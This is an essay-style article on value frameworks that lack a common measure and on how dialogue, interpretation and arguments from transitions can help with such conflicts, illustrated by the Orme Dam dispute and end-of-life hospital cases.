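# Resolving conflicts between incommensurable value frameworks through dialogue

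## What makes value frameworks incommensurable

A value framework is a connected set of values, concepts and standards of argument through which people describe and judge a situation. Religious traditions, professions, political movements and schools of economics all provide such frameworks. Two frameworks are incommensurable when they lack a common measure. People who hold incommensurable frameworks often have to decide things together, as neighbours, colleagues or citizens. Each side then offers reasons that the other discounts or does not recognise, and the two share no standard for settling who is right. How far dialogue can help them depends a good deal on what kind of common measure they lack.

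The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. A square with sides 1 unit long has a diagonal √2 units long. Because √2 is not a ratio of two whole numbers, no ruler, however short, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal. The two lengths have no common unit, but the diagonal is still clearly longer.

Modern philosophers use "incommensurable" for two conditions that are easy to confuse. The first is the lack of a common scale for ranking. Liberty and equality are the stock example, since no unit seems to exist for weighing a gain in one against a loss in the other. The second is the lack of a shared vocabulary. The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend called rival theories incommensurable when the concepts of one are hard to state in the terms of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives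 Aristotle's and Newton's physics as an example. Aristotle's term usually translated as "motion" covers the ripening of a fruit as well as the flight of a stone, and no term in Newton's mechanics covers that whole class.

Moral vocabularies can be conceptually incommensurable, meaning that one framework's key concepts cannot be fully stated in the terms of another. Two siblings who quarrel over whether to spend an inheritance on travel or on a house may understand each other perfectly and lack only a common scale for comparing the options. When a secular doctor and a devout family quarrel over whether a treatment is "futile", they may also lack some of the shared vocabulary needed to understand each other.

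### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

The best-known example of options without a common scale comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. The two do not seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and to most people it does not seem to.

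The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Let A be the legal career, B the musical one, A+ the improved legal career, and V whatever consideration the chooser uses to compare them. All four lines compare the careers by V alone.

1. Neither of the two original careers, A and B, beats the other.
2. The improved career, A+, beats A.
3. Even so, A+ does not beat B.
4. So A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally good.

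Line 1 rules out A being better or worse than B. Lines 2 and 3 rule out their being equally good. If they were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, but by line 3 A+ is not better than B. Specifying V matters because two careers may not be comparable as sources of purpose even though one clearly offers the steadier income.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive comparison holds between them. To conclude that options are incomparable, the argument needs a further premise, which Chang calls the trichotomy thesis: "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. Incomparable options also lack a common scale, since any two positions on a scale can be compared. But options that lack a common scale may still be comparable. For example, the side and diagonal of a square have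 no common unit of length, yet the diagonal is longer. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, which has caused some confusion in the literature.

The philosopher John Broome thinks the example shows only that "better" is a vague word. He compares a single musical career with a range of legal careers, from dreadful to superb. The musical career is better than the worst legal careers and worse than the best, but there is a zone in the middle where neither is clearly better. Someone who believes in incomparability says that within this zone it is false that the legal career is better and false that the musical career is better. Broome says these claims are neither true nor false, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

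Broome's argument rests on a principle about comparatives: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. If the upper edge of the zone were blurred, it would be false there that the music is better and not quite false that the law is. By the principle, the law would then simply be better, so the edge would not be blurred after all. A zone where it is false that either is better would therefore need perfectly sharp edges. Broome finds that incredible and concludes that the whole zone is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle, and other defenders of the vagueness reading appeal to economy instead. They argue that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so there is no need to add a stranger relation.

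Chang accepts the four lines but rejects the trichotomy. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is more creative, and their arts differ too much for the two to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a plainly poor one. Mozart is more creative than the poor sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang's key premise is that a small difference of a single kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If that holds at every step back up the series, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is more creative and they are not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them, which she calls being "on a par". Several philosophers distrust this argument because it resembles the old puzzle in which a heap of sand remains a heap after losing any one grain,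 and so even after losing them all.

The choice between these readings affects how one should regard an opponent. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If two plans for a valley are on a par, two residents can rank them in opposite orders without either being mistaken. If the trichotomy holds without any vagueness and the plans are comparable, at least one resident is wrong.

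### Choosing without a scale

People can make a reasoned choice between values without a common scale. Henry Richardson distinguishes strong commensurability, the thesis that one common value ranks the options in every conflict, from weak commensurability, the thesis that some value ranks them in each conflict, though not necessarily the same one each time. A hospital might let urgency decide who gets the last bed and consent decide whether an operation goes ahead, without one value underlying both decisions. Someone who rejects the strong thesis can still accept the weak one and have a reason for every choice. James Griffin's "trumping" also orders values without a scale. If any amount of one value outranks any amount of another, there is no rate at which one can be traded for the other, but it is still clear which to prefer.

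The difficult cases are those in which no true ranking exists. Chang holds that comparative facts make a choice correct, and on that view nothing justifies choosing either of two incomparable options. The economist Amartya Sen avoids this conclusion by distinguishing optimising from maximising. Optimising means choosing an option at least as good as every alternative, which incomparability can make impossible. Maximising means choosing an option when no alternative is better, and either of Raz's careers meets that condition. Isaac Levi instead proposed that an option is eligible only if it is best by at least one relevant consideration.

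Sen's and Levi's rules differ on compromises. Suppose one plan is best for housing, another is best for a wetland, and a third is second-best for both but not ranked below either rival overall. Sen's rule permits the third plan, while Levi's excludes it because it is best for neither housing nor the wetland. Anyone who wants to defend a compromise between incommensurable values therefore has some reason to prefer Sen's rule.

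Permissive rules are also risky, because they can let someone end up much worse off through a series of choices that each look justified. The clarinettist might later swap her career for a slightly worse legal one, which is also on a par with music, and then keep making similar swaps. Broome sees no puzzle if she has really changed her mind. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that careers benefit from commitment, so whatever made a career worth choosing also counts against continual switching. Hsieh's reply works better for careers than for something like a yearly budget.

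### Pluralists, monists and relativists

Most philosophers who believe in incommensurable values are value pluralists, who hold that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, gave the view its best-known modern statement in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He argued that people have many goals, that these goals always compete, and that not all of them can be measured on a common scale. Political life will therefore always involve loss, however much knowledge or goodwill improves.

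The monist replies that a common value always exists, whether or not people can see it. Donald Regan claims that if any two things are specified well enough, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. On his account, people hesitate over law and music because human judgement is limited. Monism has the advantage of simplicity, and it explains why people so often manage to weigh unlike things. But it does not guarantee comparability. Chang points out that even a single value may come in different qualities as well as quantities, as John Stuart Mill thought of pleasure, and that differences in quality might block a comparison.

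The monist's reply is also of limited use in settling disputes, even if a common value exists. Both parties may believe in one ultimate value but disagree about what it is. Or they may agree that it is human welfare but disagree about whether a severed tie to ancestral land is a loss of welfare or of something else.

People often confuse pluralism with perspectivism and relativism. Perspectivism is the view that all judgement is made from some perspective. This does not by itself make all perspectives equally good, since one may be better informed or more coherent than another. Relativism is the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a framework. A pluralist can reject relativism and hold that torture is wrong for everyone, while still finding no common scale for comparing liberty and equality. Conceptual incommensurability does not directly imply relativism either.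 Donald Davidson doubted that a wholly untranslatable scheme of concepts makes sense, and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that a moral tradition can fail by its own standards.

### The Orme Dam

A dispute in Arizona shows both kinds of incommensurability. From the 1940s the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the western states, wanted to build one where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, east of Phoenix. President Johnson signed the law authorising Orme Dam "or suitable alternative" on 30 September 1968, according to the Bureau's history of the larger project. The reservoir would have covered much of the Fort McDowell reservation, home of the Yavapai. Cooper (2020), in *Waters Resist*, puts the share at nearly two thirds, while other accounts say it was nearer half.

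The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *43 USC 1522*, directed the Secretary of the Interior to offer fair market value for the land. The Christian Science Monitor's *Orme dam and the Yavapai*, from October 1981, reports that the usually quoted sum of $33 million, about $75,000 a person, was a 1973 estimate and that the government had not yet made a formal offer. The plan also included some 2,500 acres of other land, according to Cooper. In a 1976 referendum the community voted 144 to 57 against selling, according to *Fort McDowell Yavapai Nation History* on the website of We-Ko-Pa, the tribe's resort, which shows that members of one community can judge differently.

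President Carter cut the dam from his budget in 1977, but floods in Phoenix soon revived the proposal, and the Bureau began a large study of the alternatives. The sociologist Wendy Espeland worked on that study for a year as a social analyst and also interviewed people on the reservation. *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland, 1994) explains that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required the Bureau to examine social and environmental effects and to compare alternatives. The Act did not require a common scale, but the planners chose one because they wanted a procedure that courts and the public would accept as objective and fair. They expressed economic effects as prices and public preferences as scores from a trade-off scheme. A "Social Well Being Account" then rated and weighted every social effect, so that the removal of the Yavapai, the removal of some non-Indian residents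 and the reduction of floods were all combined into a single number for each plan.

Many Yavapai objected to putting any figure on the land. They spoke of "participating with the land", which they could do only where their ancestors had lived and were buried. One teenager told Espeland, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." Espeland connects this attitude with an argument of Raz's. People offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month are usually indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. On Espeland's reading, being Yavapai involved a similar refusal about land. Chang objects to Raz that this kind of incommensurability depends on which social practices a person has joined. That seems right, and it fits this dispute fairly well, since the planners had joined different practices from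 the Yavapai.

The study also lacked terms for some of what mattered to the Yavapai. The planners' model compared the future states that each plan would cause. When Theodore Roosevelt created the reservation in 1903, he promised the Yavapai that nobody would force them off their land again. That promise was the same whichever plan went ahead, so the model had no place for it. "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise'?" one man asked Espeland. The planners understood what a promise is, but the study's formal language could not express some Yavapai concepts. As a result, some officials and politicians mistook the refusal to name a price for a bargaining tactic, the closest equivalent in their own terms.

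In September 1981 about a hundred Yavapai walked 32 miles to the state capitol in protest. Soon afterwards an advisory committee to the governor recommended a different set of dams, and in November Interior Secretary James Watt announced that Orme would not go ahead. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Central Arizona Project Construction* dates his announcement to 6 November, while the We-Ko-Pa history dates it to 12 November.

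The Yavapai won, but this is weak evidence that anyone had come to see the land as they did. According to the study's figures, reported in The Christian Science Monitor, the favoured alternative cost $746 million, compared with $764 million for Orme Dam, and gave nearly the same flood protection. The committee cited cost and the likelihood of years in court, as well as the harm to the Yavapai. The alternative was acceptable by the planners' own measures, and Espeland thinks the Bureau would surely have built the dam if no acceptable alternative had existed.

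### Why an outside arbiter does not remove the problem

Such disputes can go to an external arbiter, meaning a person, rule or system outside the dispute whose verdict binds the parties whether or not they accept its reasons. Watt had that power over Orme Dam, and his decision ended the matter. But showing each side that the decision was right would require a neutral standpoint, from which one could judge the frameworks without relying on the standards of any of them.

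It is hard to see what neutral standard Watt could have used. If he had gone by the weighted accounts, he would have assumed that land has a price, which was the point at issue. If he had treated the land as beyond price, he would have taken the Yavapai side. Counting heads would not have been neutral either, because the idea that the needs of a larger number outweigh a promise to a smaller one is itself a moral position, and many people reject it. Cooper quotes a 1975 newspaper editorial that relied on such a count, finding it inconceivable that a court would put 456 people's needs before those of more than a million.

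The parties may still have good reasons to accept an arbiter. Each may prefer a binding decision to endless conflict, trust a particular judge, or think a particular procedure fair. The arbiter's standard then has authority because both frameworks contain some reason to honour it. The parties have to find out for themselves whether they share such reasons, since imposing a verdict from outside would not settle that question.

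## Understanding a framework from outside it

Before two people can argue about a decision, each has to understand what the other is claiming. When they lack a shared vocabulary, a listener can recognise every word and still miss the claim. Suppose a man lies unconscious on a ventilator with almost no chance of waking. His doctor tells the family that it would be cruel to continue. The family answer that his life is sacred. Both sides accept the scans and the prognosis, yet each thinks the other has missed something obvious.

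### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call concepts such as "cruel", "sacred", "generous" and "cowardly" thick because people use them to describe and judge at the same time. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", express a verdict with very little description. People can begin to picture an act when they hear that it was cruel, but not when they hear only that it was wrong.

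Bergqvist (2018), in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, takes two features of thick concepts from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A thick concept is world-guided, meaning that a statement using it can be true or false. It is also action-guiding, meaning that when it applies, someone often has a reason to act. On Bergqvist's reading of Williams, only people who endorse the concept have that reason. For example, a visitor may learn which grove the villagers call sacred and still see no reason of his own not to cut down its trees.

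Many philosophers now doubt that a thick concept can be split into a neutral description and a moral verdict. If it could, "cruel" would mean "causes suffering" plus "and that is bad", and the doctor and the family could agree on the description before arguing about the verdict. R. M. Hare thought that adopting a set of concepts was separable in this way from adopting a moral view. But the things that fall under a thick concept may share no feature that a neutral observer could pick out, a property Bergqvist calls shapelessness. A taunt, a forced march and a week of silence can all be cruel, and nothing obvious unites them except the kind of wrong they involve. Someone who missed the point of the concept could memorise a hundred past cases and still not know whether the next one was cruel.

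Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, argued against Hare in 1956 that moral disagreement can come from different visions of the world, in which evaluative and factual beliefs are thoroughly mixed. One party may then be unable to see how the other "goes on" to apply a word to new cases, or why anyone would want to. In the hospital, the doctor's idea of cruelty draws her attention to the patient's grimace when a nurse clears his airway. The family's idea of the sacred draws theirs to his warm hand, and to the fact that somebody would have to switch the machine off. Both sides have their facts right, but what is central to one is barely a detail to the other, so telling everyone to stick to the facts would not help much.

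Murdoch thought that some visions are better than others. In her view, seeing a situation justly takes patience and discipline, and people can do it well or badly.

### Davidson's argument

Concepts affect much of what people notice, but Donald Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that it makes no sense to say people with different concepts live in different worlds, at least in the strong version of that claim. He pointed out that its defenders usually explain the supposedly alien outlook in ordinary language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", and then used English to say what Hopi sentences meant.

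Davidson assumes that two people have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that cannot be translated into each other. He then asks whether translation could fail completely. An observer could say that it had only by recognising some activity as a language without being able to translate any significant part of it. Defenders of the idea of different conceptual schemes say that a language is whatever organises, or fits, the world or experience.

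Davidson replies that nobody can organise a closet without arranging the shoes and shirts inside it. To organise experience, a language would likewise need items to sort, such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, and a language that sorted those would be very like our own. As for fitting, a theory that fits all possible evidence is true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson thinks we cannot understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to produce, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as "'La nieve es blanca' is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white." Here "snow is white" translates the Spanish sentence. Without a translation, we could not say what would make an alien sentence true.

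Davidson explains partial failure of translation with an example from sailing. Ketches and yawls are similar boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails by, and your companion admires the handsome "yawl". He may have mistaken the boat, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more probably uses the word differently from you. You cannot work out what he means without assuming something about his beliefs, which you cannot work out until you know what he means. The only way to start is to assume that he is right about most things. Davidson says that anyone who wants to understand others has to make this assumption, which is called the principle of charity. Once you agree on enough to translate, you can describe the remaining differences as differences of concepts or of opinion, and the evidence does not settle which. Davidson concludes that we could never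 judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, notes that a scheme might relate to the world in some way other than organising or fitting it, which would leave the argument against total failure incomplete. But he adds that the argument from charity, if it works, rules out total failure as well.

For people in a dispute, a different reply matters more: even if Davidson is mostly right, a partial failure of translation is enough to cause trouble. Davidson himself accepts that one language may have a word with no counterpart in another, and that such local failures are intelligible because translation succeeds all around them. The doctor and the family may understand nearly all of each other's sentences but not the one on which the decision depends. Conceptual incommensurability requires no more than this.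 The philosopher Margit Sutrop claims that people could resolve some moral disagreements only by adopting perspectives that are conceptually unavailable to them. "Unavailable" seems too strong in general, since adults do learn new concepts, but it may well describe people's situation when a discussion begins.

Charity is good advice for the doctor, who should suspect a difference in meaning before stupidity, but it can also mislead. The officials who thought the Yavapai were bargaining when they refused to name a price were being charitable in a way, since they assumed a motive like their own. Goldberg points out that charity limits the possible interpretations without settling on one. An interpreter who stops at the first reading that makes the other person sensible will often have attributed his own way of thinking to them. The remedy is to offer the reading to the other person and let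 them correct it.

### Gadamer and Taylor on how understanding grows

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer gave one account of how people correct their understanding of another view in *Truth and Method* (1960). He used the word "horizon" for everything a person can see from their own standpoint. A horizon consists partly of expectations inherited from a tradition. Gadamer called these "prejudices" but did not mean to condemn them, because nobody can begin to interpret anything without expectations. In his view, people cannot step out of their own horizon and into someone else's. They learn when a text or a speaker defies an expectation, which makes them notice the expectation and ask what question the puzzling statement was meant to answer. As they do this, their horizon widens to include what the other person sees, which Gadamer called a "fusion of horizons".

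Suppose a dying patient's family keep asking the doctor to "do everything". She assumes they are hoping for a cure, so she repeats the prognosis. They nod and ask again. They have evidently understood the odds, so she asks what they think it would mean to stop treatment. They say it would mean abandoning him, because their tradition is to keep watch with the dying. She now sees that their request was about loyalty, and she may start to wonder what doctors owe patients they cannot cure. The family may in turn learn that the ventilator causes a kind of distress they had not considered. The doctor and the family might still disagree about whether to switch it off.

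Jürgen Habermas objected that Gadamer trusted tradition too much, because a common understanding can hide the power of one party over another. For example, a frightened family in a hospital may well describe their wishes in the doctor's words.

In *Understanding and ethnocentricity*, an essay from the 1980s that his publisher put online in 2012, Charles Taylor (2012) considers how social scientists should study societies unlike their own. People use theories to define themselves as well as to explain things, so the people under study already have their own account of what they are doing. If researchers simply adopt that account, they can never criticize it. If they replace it with the categories of their own society, they may entirely misdescribe what those people are doing. Taylor recommends what he calls a language of perspicuous contrast, in which both ways of life appear as alternative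 responses to a concern the two societies share.

Taylor's example is magic. Some anthropologists treated a ritual as mistaken technology, a failed attempt to control nature. Others treated it as symbolic, a way of expressing a community's place in the world. He thinks both readings assume a modern division between controlling nature and being in tune with it. In a language of perspicuous contrast, one would say that all societies have to deal with both concerns, and that some pursue them in a single practice while modern societies have separated them. The separation then appears as one option among others, which has brought enormous gains in control and perhaps some loss.

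Taylor's method usefully produces an explicit statement that each party can inspect and reject. In the hospital case, someone might propose that both sides want to honour a life at its end, one by preventing suffering and the other by keeping watch until death comes by itself. Choosing the common concern is difficult. If the hospital describes the two positions as "approaches to end-of-life care", it has already made the matter a medical one, and the family might reasonably refuse the description. A language of perspicuous contrast is therefore a proposal that both sides must find acceptable, and it gives nobody a neutral standpoint.

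### Fogelin and deep disagreement

Even people who understand each other may have no common ground to argue from. Robert Fogelin (1985/2005) claims in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* that argument cannot settle some disagreements.

In his first example, a driver running errands explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last, and his companion objects that the ice cream will melt. They can argue because they both know the local roads and like their fish fresh and their ice cream frozen, though neither needs to say so. In a normal argument, people also agree on how to settle questions. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look in the record book.

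A deep disagreement comes from a clash of framework propositions, the underlying commitments that give people's arguments their force. Fogelin takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some propositions to hinges that must stay in place for a door to turn. One of Fogelin's cases is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents say that quotas are unfair to individuals, since some beneficiaries never suffered from prejudice and some who bear the burden never profited from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another as a group, so the injured group has a claim against the other. The two sides might accept all the same history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims. Similarly, people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree on when the heartbeat begins, and even on the sanctity of human life, without agreeing on the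 moral status of the fetus.

Fogelin doubts that people can resolve a clash between frameworks by bringing their framework propositions into the open and discussing them directly. Someone who says that the fetus is a person may hold that belief as part of a religious tradition, with its own revelation, examples and ways of living. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such disagreements and that only persuasion is left. But he does not claim that they are common, and he notes that people who clash over one framework can often reason well together about other things.

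Fogelin and Davidson both hold that people can disagree only against a background of agreement. Davidson infers that speakers always have a great deal in common. Even if he is right, that agreement may not help resolve a particular dispute, because it may concern other subjects. Two people can share many beliefs about rivers, prices and the weather, none of which bears on the status of a fetus.

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replies that the parties to Fogelin's examples do argue, sometimes very well. He thinks shared beliefs mostly result from argument, and that people need much less in common at the start than Fogelin supposes. Each side can show hidden strengths in its own view and hidden weaknesses in the other, and both may change their views. Lugg even thought the debate about quotas was already moving towards a position both sides could accept. But when the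 US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, the justices divided sharply, and the ruling did not produce a common view in the country. This does not refute Lugg's general claim, because he set no deadline for agreement, but the lack of a deadline also makes the claim hard to test.

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman argues that a rational resolution is always available. If two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series and find two equally reliable books that give opposite answers, both should suspend judgement. Doing so resolves their disagreement, though not the issue itself. Feldman sees no reason to treat framework propositions differently. A person's evidence, broadly understood, supports the proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and one attitude is reasonable in each case.

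Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that suspending judgement is a thin sort of resolution. If two people suspend judgement about a proposition h, they agree only on "h or not h", which carries no information. A substantial resolution would give them common ground on the propositions that matter to the issue. The objection is strong for anyone who has to act. If everyone at the bedside suspends judgement overnight, the ventilator keeps running, which is in effect what the family wanted. Feldman's reply also assumes that the two sides recognise the same things as evidence, but one side may cite a revelation that the other does not count as evidence.

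Henderson suggests reading Fogelin as claiming that argument becomes harder as common ground shrinks, until it is impossible in practice. She also mentions Dana Phillips's proposal that people can argue productively without sharing beliefs about the issue if they share a commitment to the procedures of argument. On this graded reading, Fogelin's claim is plausible and much less discouraging. People in the middle of a dispute can seldom tell whether they have reached a clash of frameworks or an unnoticed misunderstanding, so they usually have reason to keep talking. The claim also concerns what people believe, so people who will never agree on whether groups have moral claims might still agree on an admissions policy.

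### The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative

Sutrop recommends stating framework propositions explicitly even when this will not resolve the disagreement, because people are better off knowing why they disagree. The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, which began at the University of Idaho in the 2000s and later moved to Michigan State University, has turned this into a practical method for research teams. Scientists from different disciplines often disagree, without realising it, about what counts as good evidence or a finished explanation.

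In a typical workshop, team members receive a list of short statements, which the initiative calls prompts. One prompt is that research must be driven by hypotheses, and another is that value-neutral science is possible. Each member marks how far they agree with each prompt. The team then discusses the prompts for an hour or more, in whatever order it chooses, while a facilitator mostly stays out of the discussion. Afterwards the members often mark the list again. The prompts' loose wording is useful because two people who gave the same score may discover that they meant different things by "hypothesis".

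In *Basic steps for dealing with problematic value pluralism*, Laursen, Crowley and Gonnerman describe what a team can do about the differences it finds. They imagine two colleagues, Juwan and Stacy, studying one component of a larger system. Juwan feels he understands the component only when he can describe how it works. Stacy cares about its effects and is happy to leave the mechanism as a black box. The team first has to identify these values and decide whether the difference is obstructing the project, since a variety of values usually helps a team.

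If the conflict is an obstruction, they see five possible responses. The team can dissolve, change the project so that the conflict no longer arises, adopt the values of some members, combine a selection from several, or create new values out of the existing ones. Juwan and Stacy, for instance, might agree on a new standard of investigating a mechanism only where it would change a prediction about effects. A team that has chosen shared values should write them down, act on them and check later whether they are working.

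Evaluations of the workshops have relied largely on questionnaires and on changes in the ratings. Participants tend to report that they understand their colleagues' views better. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because people may overrate what they learned after a pleasant morning of discussion, and few of the results concern whether the team later did better research. In a longer paper from 2021, Laursen, Gonnerman and Crowley argue that such dialogue is good at detecting troublesome differences in values but less good at coordinating them. Research teams are also an easy case because their members have chosen a common project and can leave it, while neighbours who share a river generally cannot leave.

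### When understanding sharpens a conflict

Misunderstanding sometimes keeps the peace. While the doctor believed that the family were hoping for a miracle, she could expect them to change their minds in time. Once she understands that they would keep watch whatever the odds, she knows that waiting will not change that. The family can no longer suppose that she doesn't know how much the patient means to them, because she does know and still thinks they are prolonging something cruel.

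Bekkers finds the same danger in an approach to moral conflict that draws on Taylor's work, in which the parties try to refine their self-understanding by entering into each other's perspective. Two people may come to understand each other well but hold on to their identities, and so deepen the conflict. It is not enough for one of them to change, either. Unless they have some criterion for telling a more refined self-understanding from a merely different one, neither can be confident that the change was an improvement or that it will last. Bekkers thinks the approach lacks such a criterion, though Taylor tries to supply something close to it with his arguments from transitions, in which a new view is judged by whether the move to it corrected an error in the old one.

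## Criticising a framework without a neutral standard

People who criticise a framework by standards its adherents reject rarely persuade them. If a hospital economist tells a devout family that another week on the ventilator will bring no benefit, they can answer that benefit is not their reason for continuing. To do better, a critic has to start from something the family already accept. Several philosophers have tried to explain how criticism of this kind can show that one framework is worse than another, even if every standard belongs to some framework.

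### MacIntyre on how traditions fail

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that people always reason from within a tradition. By a tradition he meant an argument that runs over generations, in which people inherit questions, texts and standards of good reasoning and then revise them. *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) lists the four traditions that MacIntyre's book follows: the Aristotelian, the Augustinian, a Scottish blend of Calvinism and Aristotle, and the liberal. Liberals set out to replace tradition with principles that any rational person would accept. They never agreed on those principles, and MacIntyre concluded that liberalism had become one more tradition.

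MacIntyre called the breakdown of a way of reasoning an epistemological crisis. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012; first published in 1977) introduces the idea with everyday cases, such as a man who believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly until he suddenly loses his job. He can no longer trust the way he read people's remarks and smiles. To recover, he needs a new account of what was going on that also explains how he came to be so badly misled.

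The adherents of a whole tradition can go through something similar. Call their tradition X and a rival tradition Y.

1. The adherents of X meet a problem that counts as a problem by their own standards.
2. They try to solve it with the resources of X and keep failing, until they lose confidence in their methods. This is the crisis.
3. The adherents of Y can solve the problem, and they can also explain why people who relied on X were bound to fail.
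4. The adherents of X then have reason, by standards they already hold, to think that Y is better on this matter.

A crisis may also end with the tradition intact. According to Lutz, MacIntyre holds that to resolve a crisis, adherents must solve the problem, explain why their tradition had been open to that kind of failure, and show how the solution and the explanation fit into the tradition's longer history. If they can do this from their own resources, they have good reason to stay. If they need a rival's resources, changing traditions can be what *MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* (2001) describes as a movement toward greater intelligibility, rather than an irrational leap.

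MacIntyre developed this account partly in answer to Thomas Kuhn. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he thought Kuhn had described scientific revolutions as if scientists questioned everything at once, which would leave them nothing to reason with. MacIntyre took from Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, the idea that a new theory is an advance when it explains both the promise and the failure of the old one.

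### Galileo and the flying stone

One of MacIntyre's examples is Galileo's physics. Aristotelian physicists held that nothing moves without a mover, but they found it hard to say what moved a thrown stone after it left the hand. Aristotle suggested that the disturbed air pushed it along, and some medieval scholars proposed that the thrower left a force in the stone. In his 1989 paper *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor works through the example and notes that philosophers at Padua searched in vain for whatever kept a projectile moving.

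Galileo and his successors held that a moving body keeps moving unless something interferes, so only a change in its motion needs a cause. If so, the Aristotelians had failed because they were looking for a cause that did not exist. An Aristotelian who learned the new physics could see that it solved a problem he had himself admitted, and why his colleagues' attempts to repair their theory had failed. Nobody could give an equally good account of how Galileo's followers ran into difficulties that Aristotle's principle explained.

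This case was fairly easy because everyone agreed that the flight of a stone needed explaining. MacIntyre's main example in moral philosophy is Thomas Aquinas, who studied both Augustinian theology and Aristotelian philosophy in the thirteenth century and saw weaknesses in each that the other revealed. On MacIntyre's account, Aristotle could not fully explain why people knowingly choose what is bad, while Augustine had the idea of a will that turns away from the good. The Augustinians had no settled place for the sciences in Aristotle's newly translated works. Aquinas built a framework that drew on both traditions. MacIntyre thought that only someone who had learned both, almost as two native languages, could have done so.

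### Taylor's arguments from transitions

Taylor observes that students who doubt whether reason can settle moral disputes soon ask for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show which side is right. In a deep dispute, nothing meets both conditions. Taylor replies that people can often do without criteria in this sense, because they can judge the move from one position to another.

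Let X be the position someone holds and Y the position a critic recommends. In an argument from transitions, the critic tries to show that moving from X to Y is a gain and that moving from Y to X would not be. The critic does not have to place X and Y on an outside scale or prove that Y is true. A later position may improve on Y, and a person who holds a third position may have no reason to move to Y. The argument therefore establishes less than an ordinary proof, such as a physicist's proof that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, which rules out every other power of the distance.

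Taylor distinguishes three forms of the argument. In one, people who accept Y can make sense of difficulties that people who accept X admit, as with the flying stone.

In another kind of case, the holders of X admit no difficulty, but they cannot explain their rivals' success. Taylor's example is again the scientific revolution, seen more broadly. Earlier thinkers wanted to understand the place of each thing in a meaningful order, and they saw explaining the world and learning how to live in it as a single task. They did not measure knowledge by prediction and control, so by their standards a better cannon was not evidence for the new science. But they did recognise a humbler kind of understanding, that of knowing one's way about, as a mechanic does under the bonnet of a car. They assumed that it could never achieve much, because they believed that material things embody the ideal forms only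 roughly. When it produced exact laws and powerful machines, they could not explain why. These results settled the dispute, and Taylor says that if the two sides had debated on Olympus before anyone had any results, neither could have won.

They may have settled less than Taylor suggests. He mentions ecological critics who think that modern technological civilisation has failed spectacularly at living in harmony with the world, which was what the older thinkers cared about. The argument shows that those thinkers were wrong about how far practical knowledge could go, but it leaves open whether anything of value was lost with their outlook. Taylor accepts elsewhere in the paper that such changes usually involve some loss.

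Taylor finds a moral parallel in the gruesome public executions of eighteenth-century France. The spectators accepted the ordinary reason for reducing pain, but they thought that a terrible crime had upset a cosmic order and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. People who stop believing in that order lose the reason for setting the condemned person's pain aside, while the ordinary reason for reducing it remains. Taylor does not claim that this was the only cause of the change in attitudes.

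In the last form, the move from X to Y itself corrects an error. Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can resent a person they love. Once he sees that people can do both, he knows that he loves her. Because he knows he reached this new opinion by clearing up a confusion, he doesn't need a further standard to compare it with the old one. Taylor thinks this is the most common kind of practical reasoning, and that a friend can help by suggesting the interpretation.

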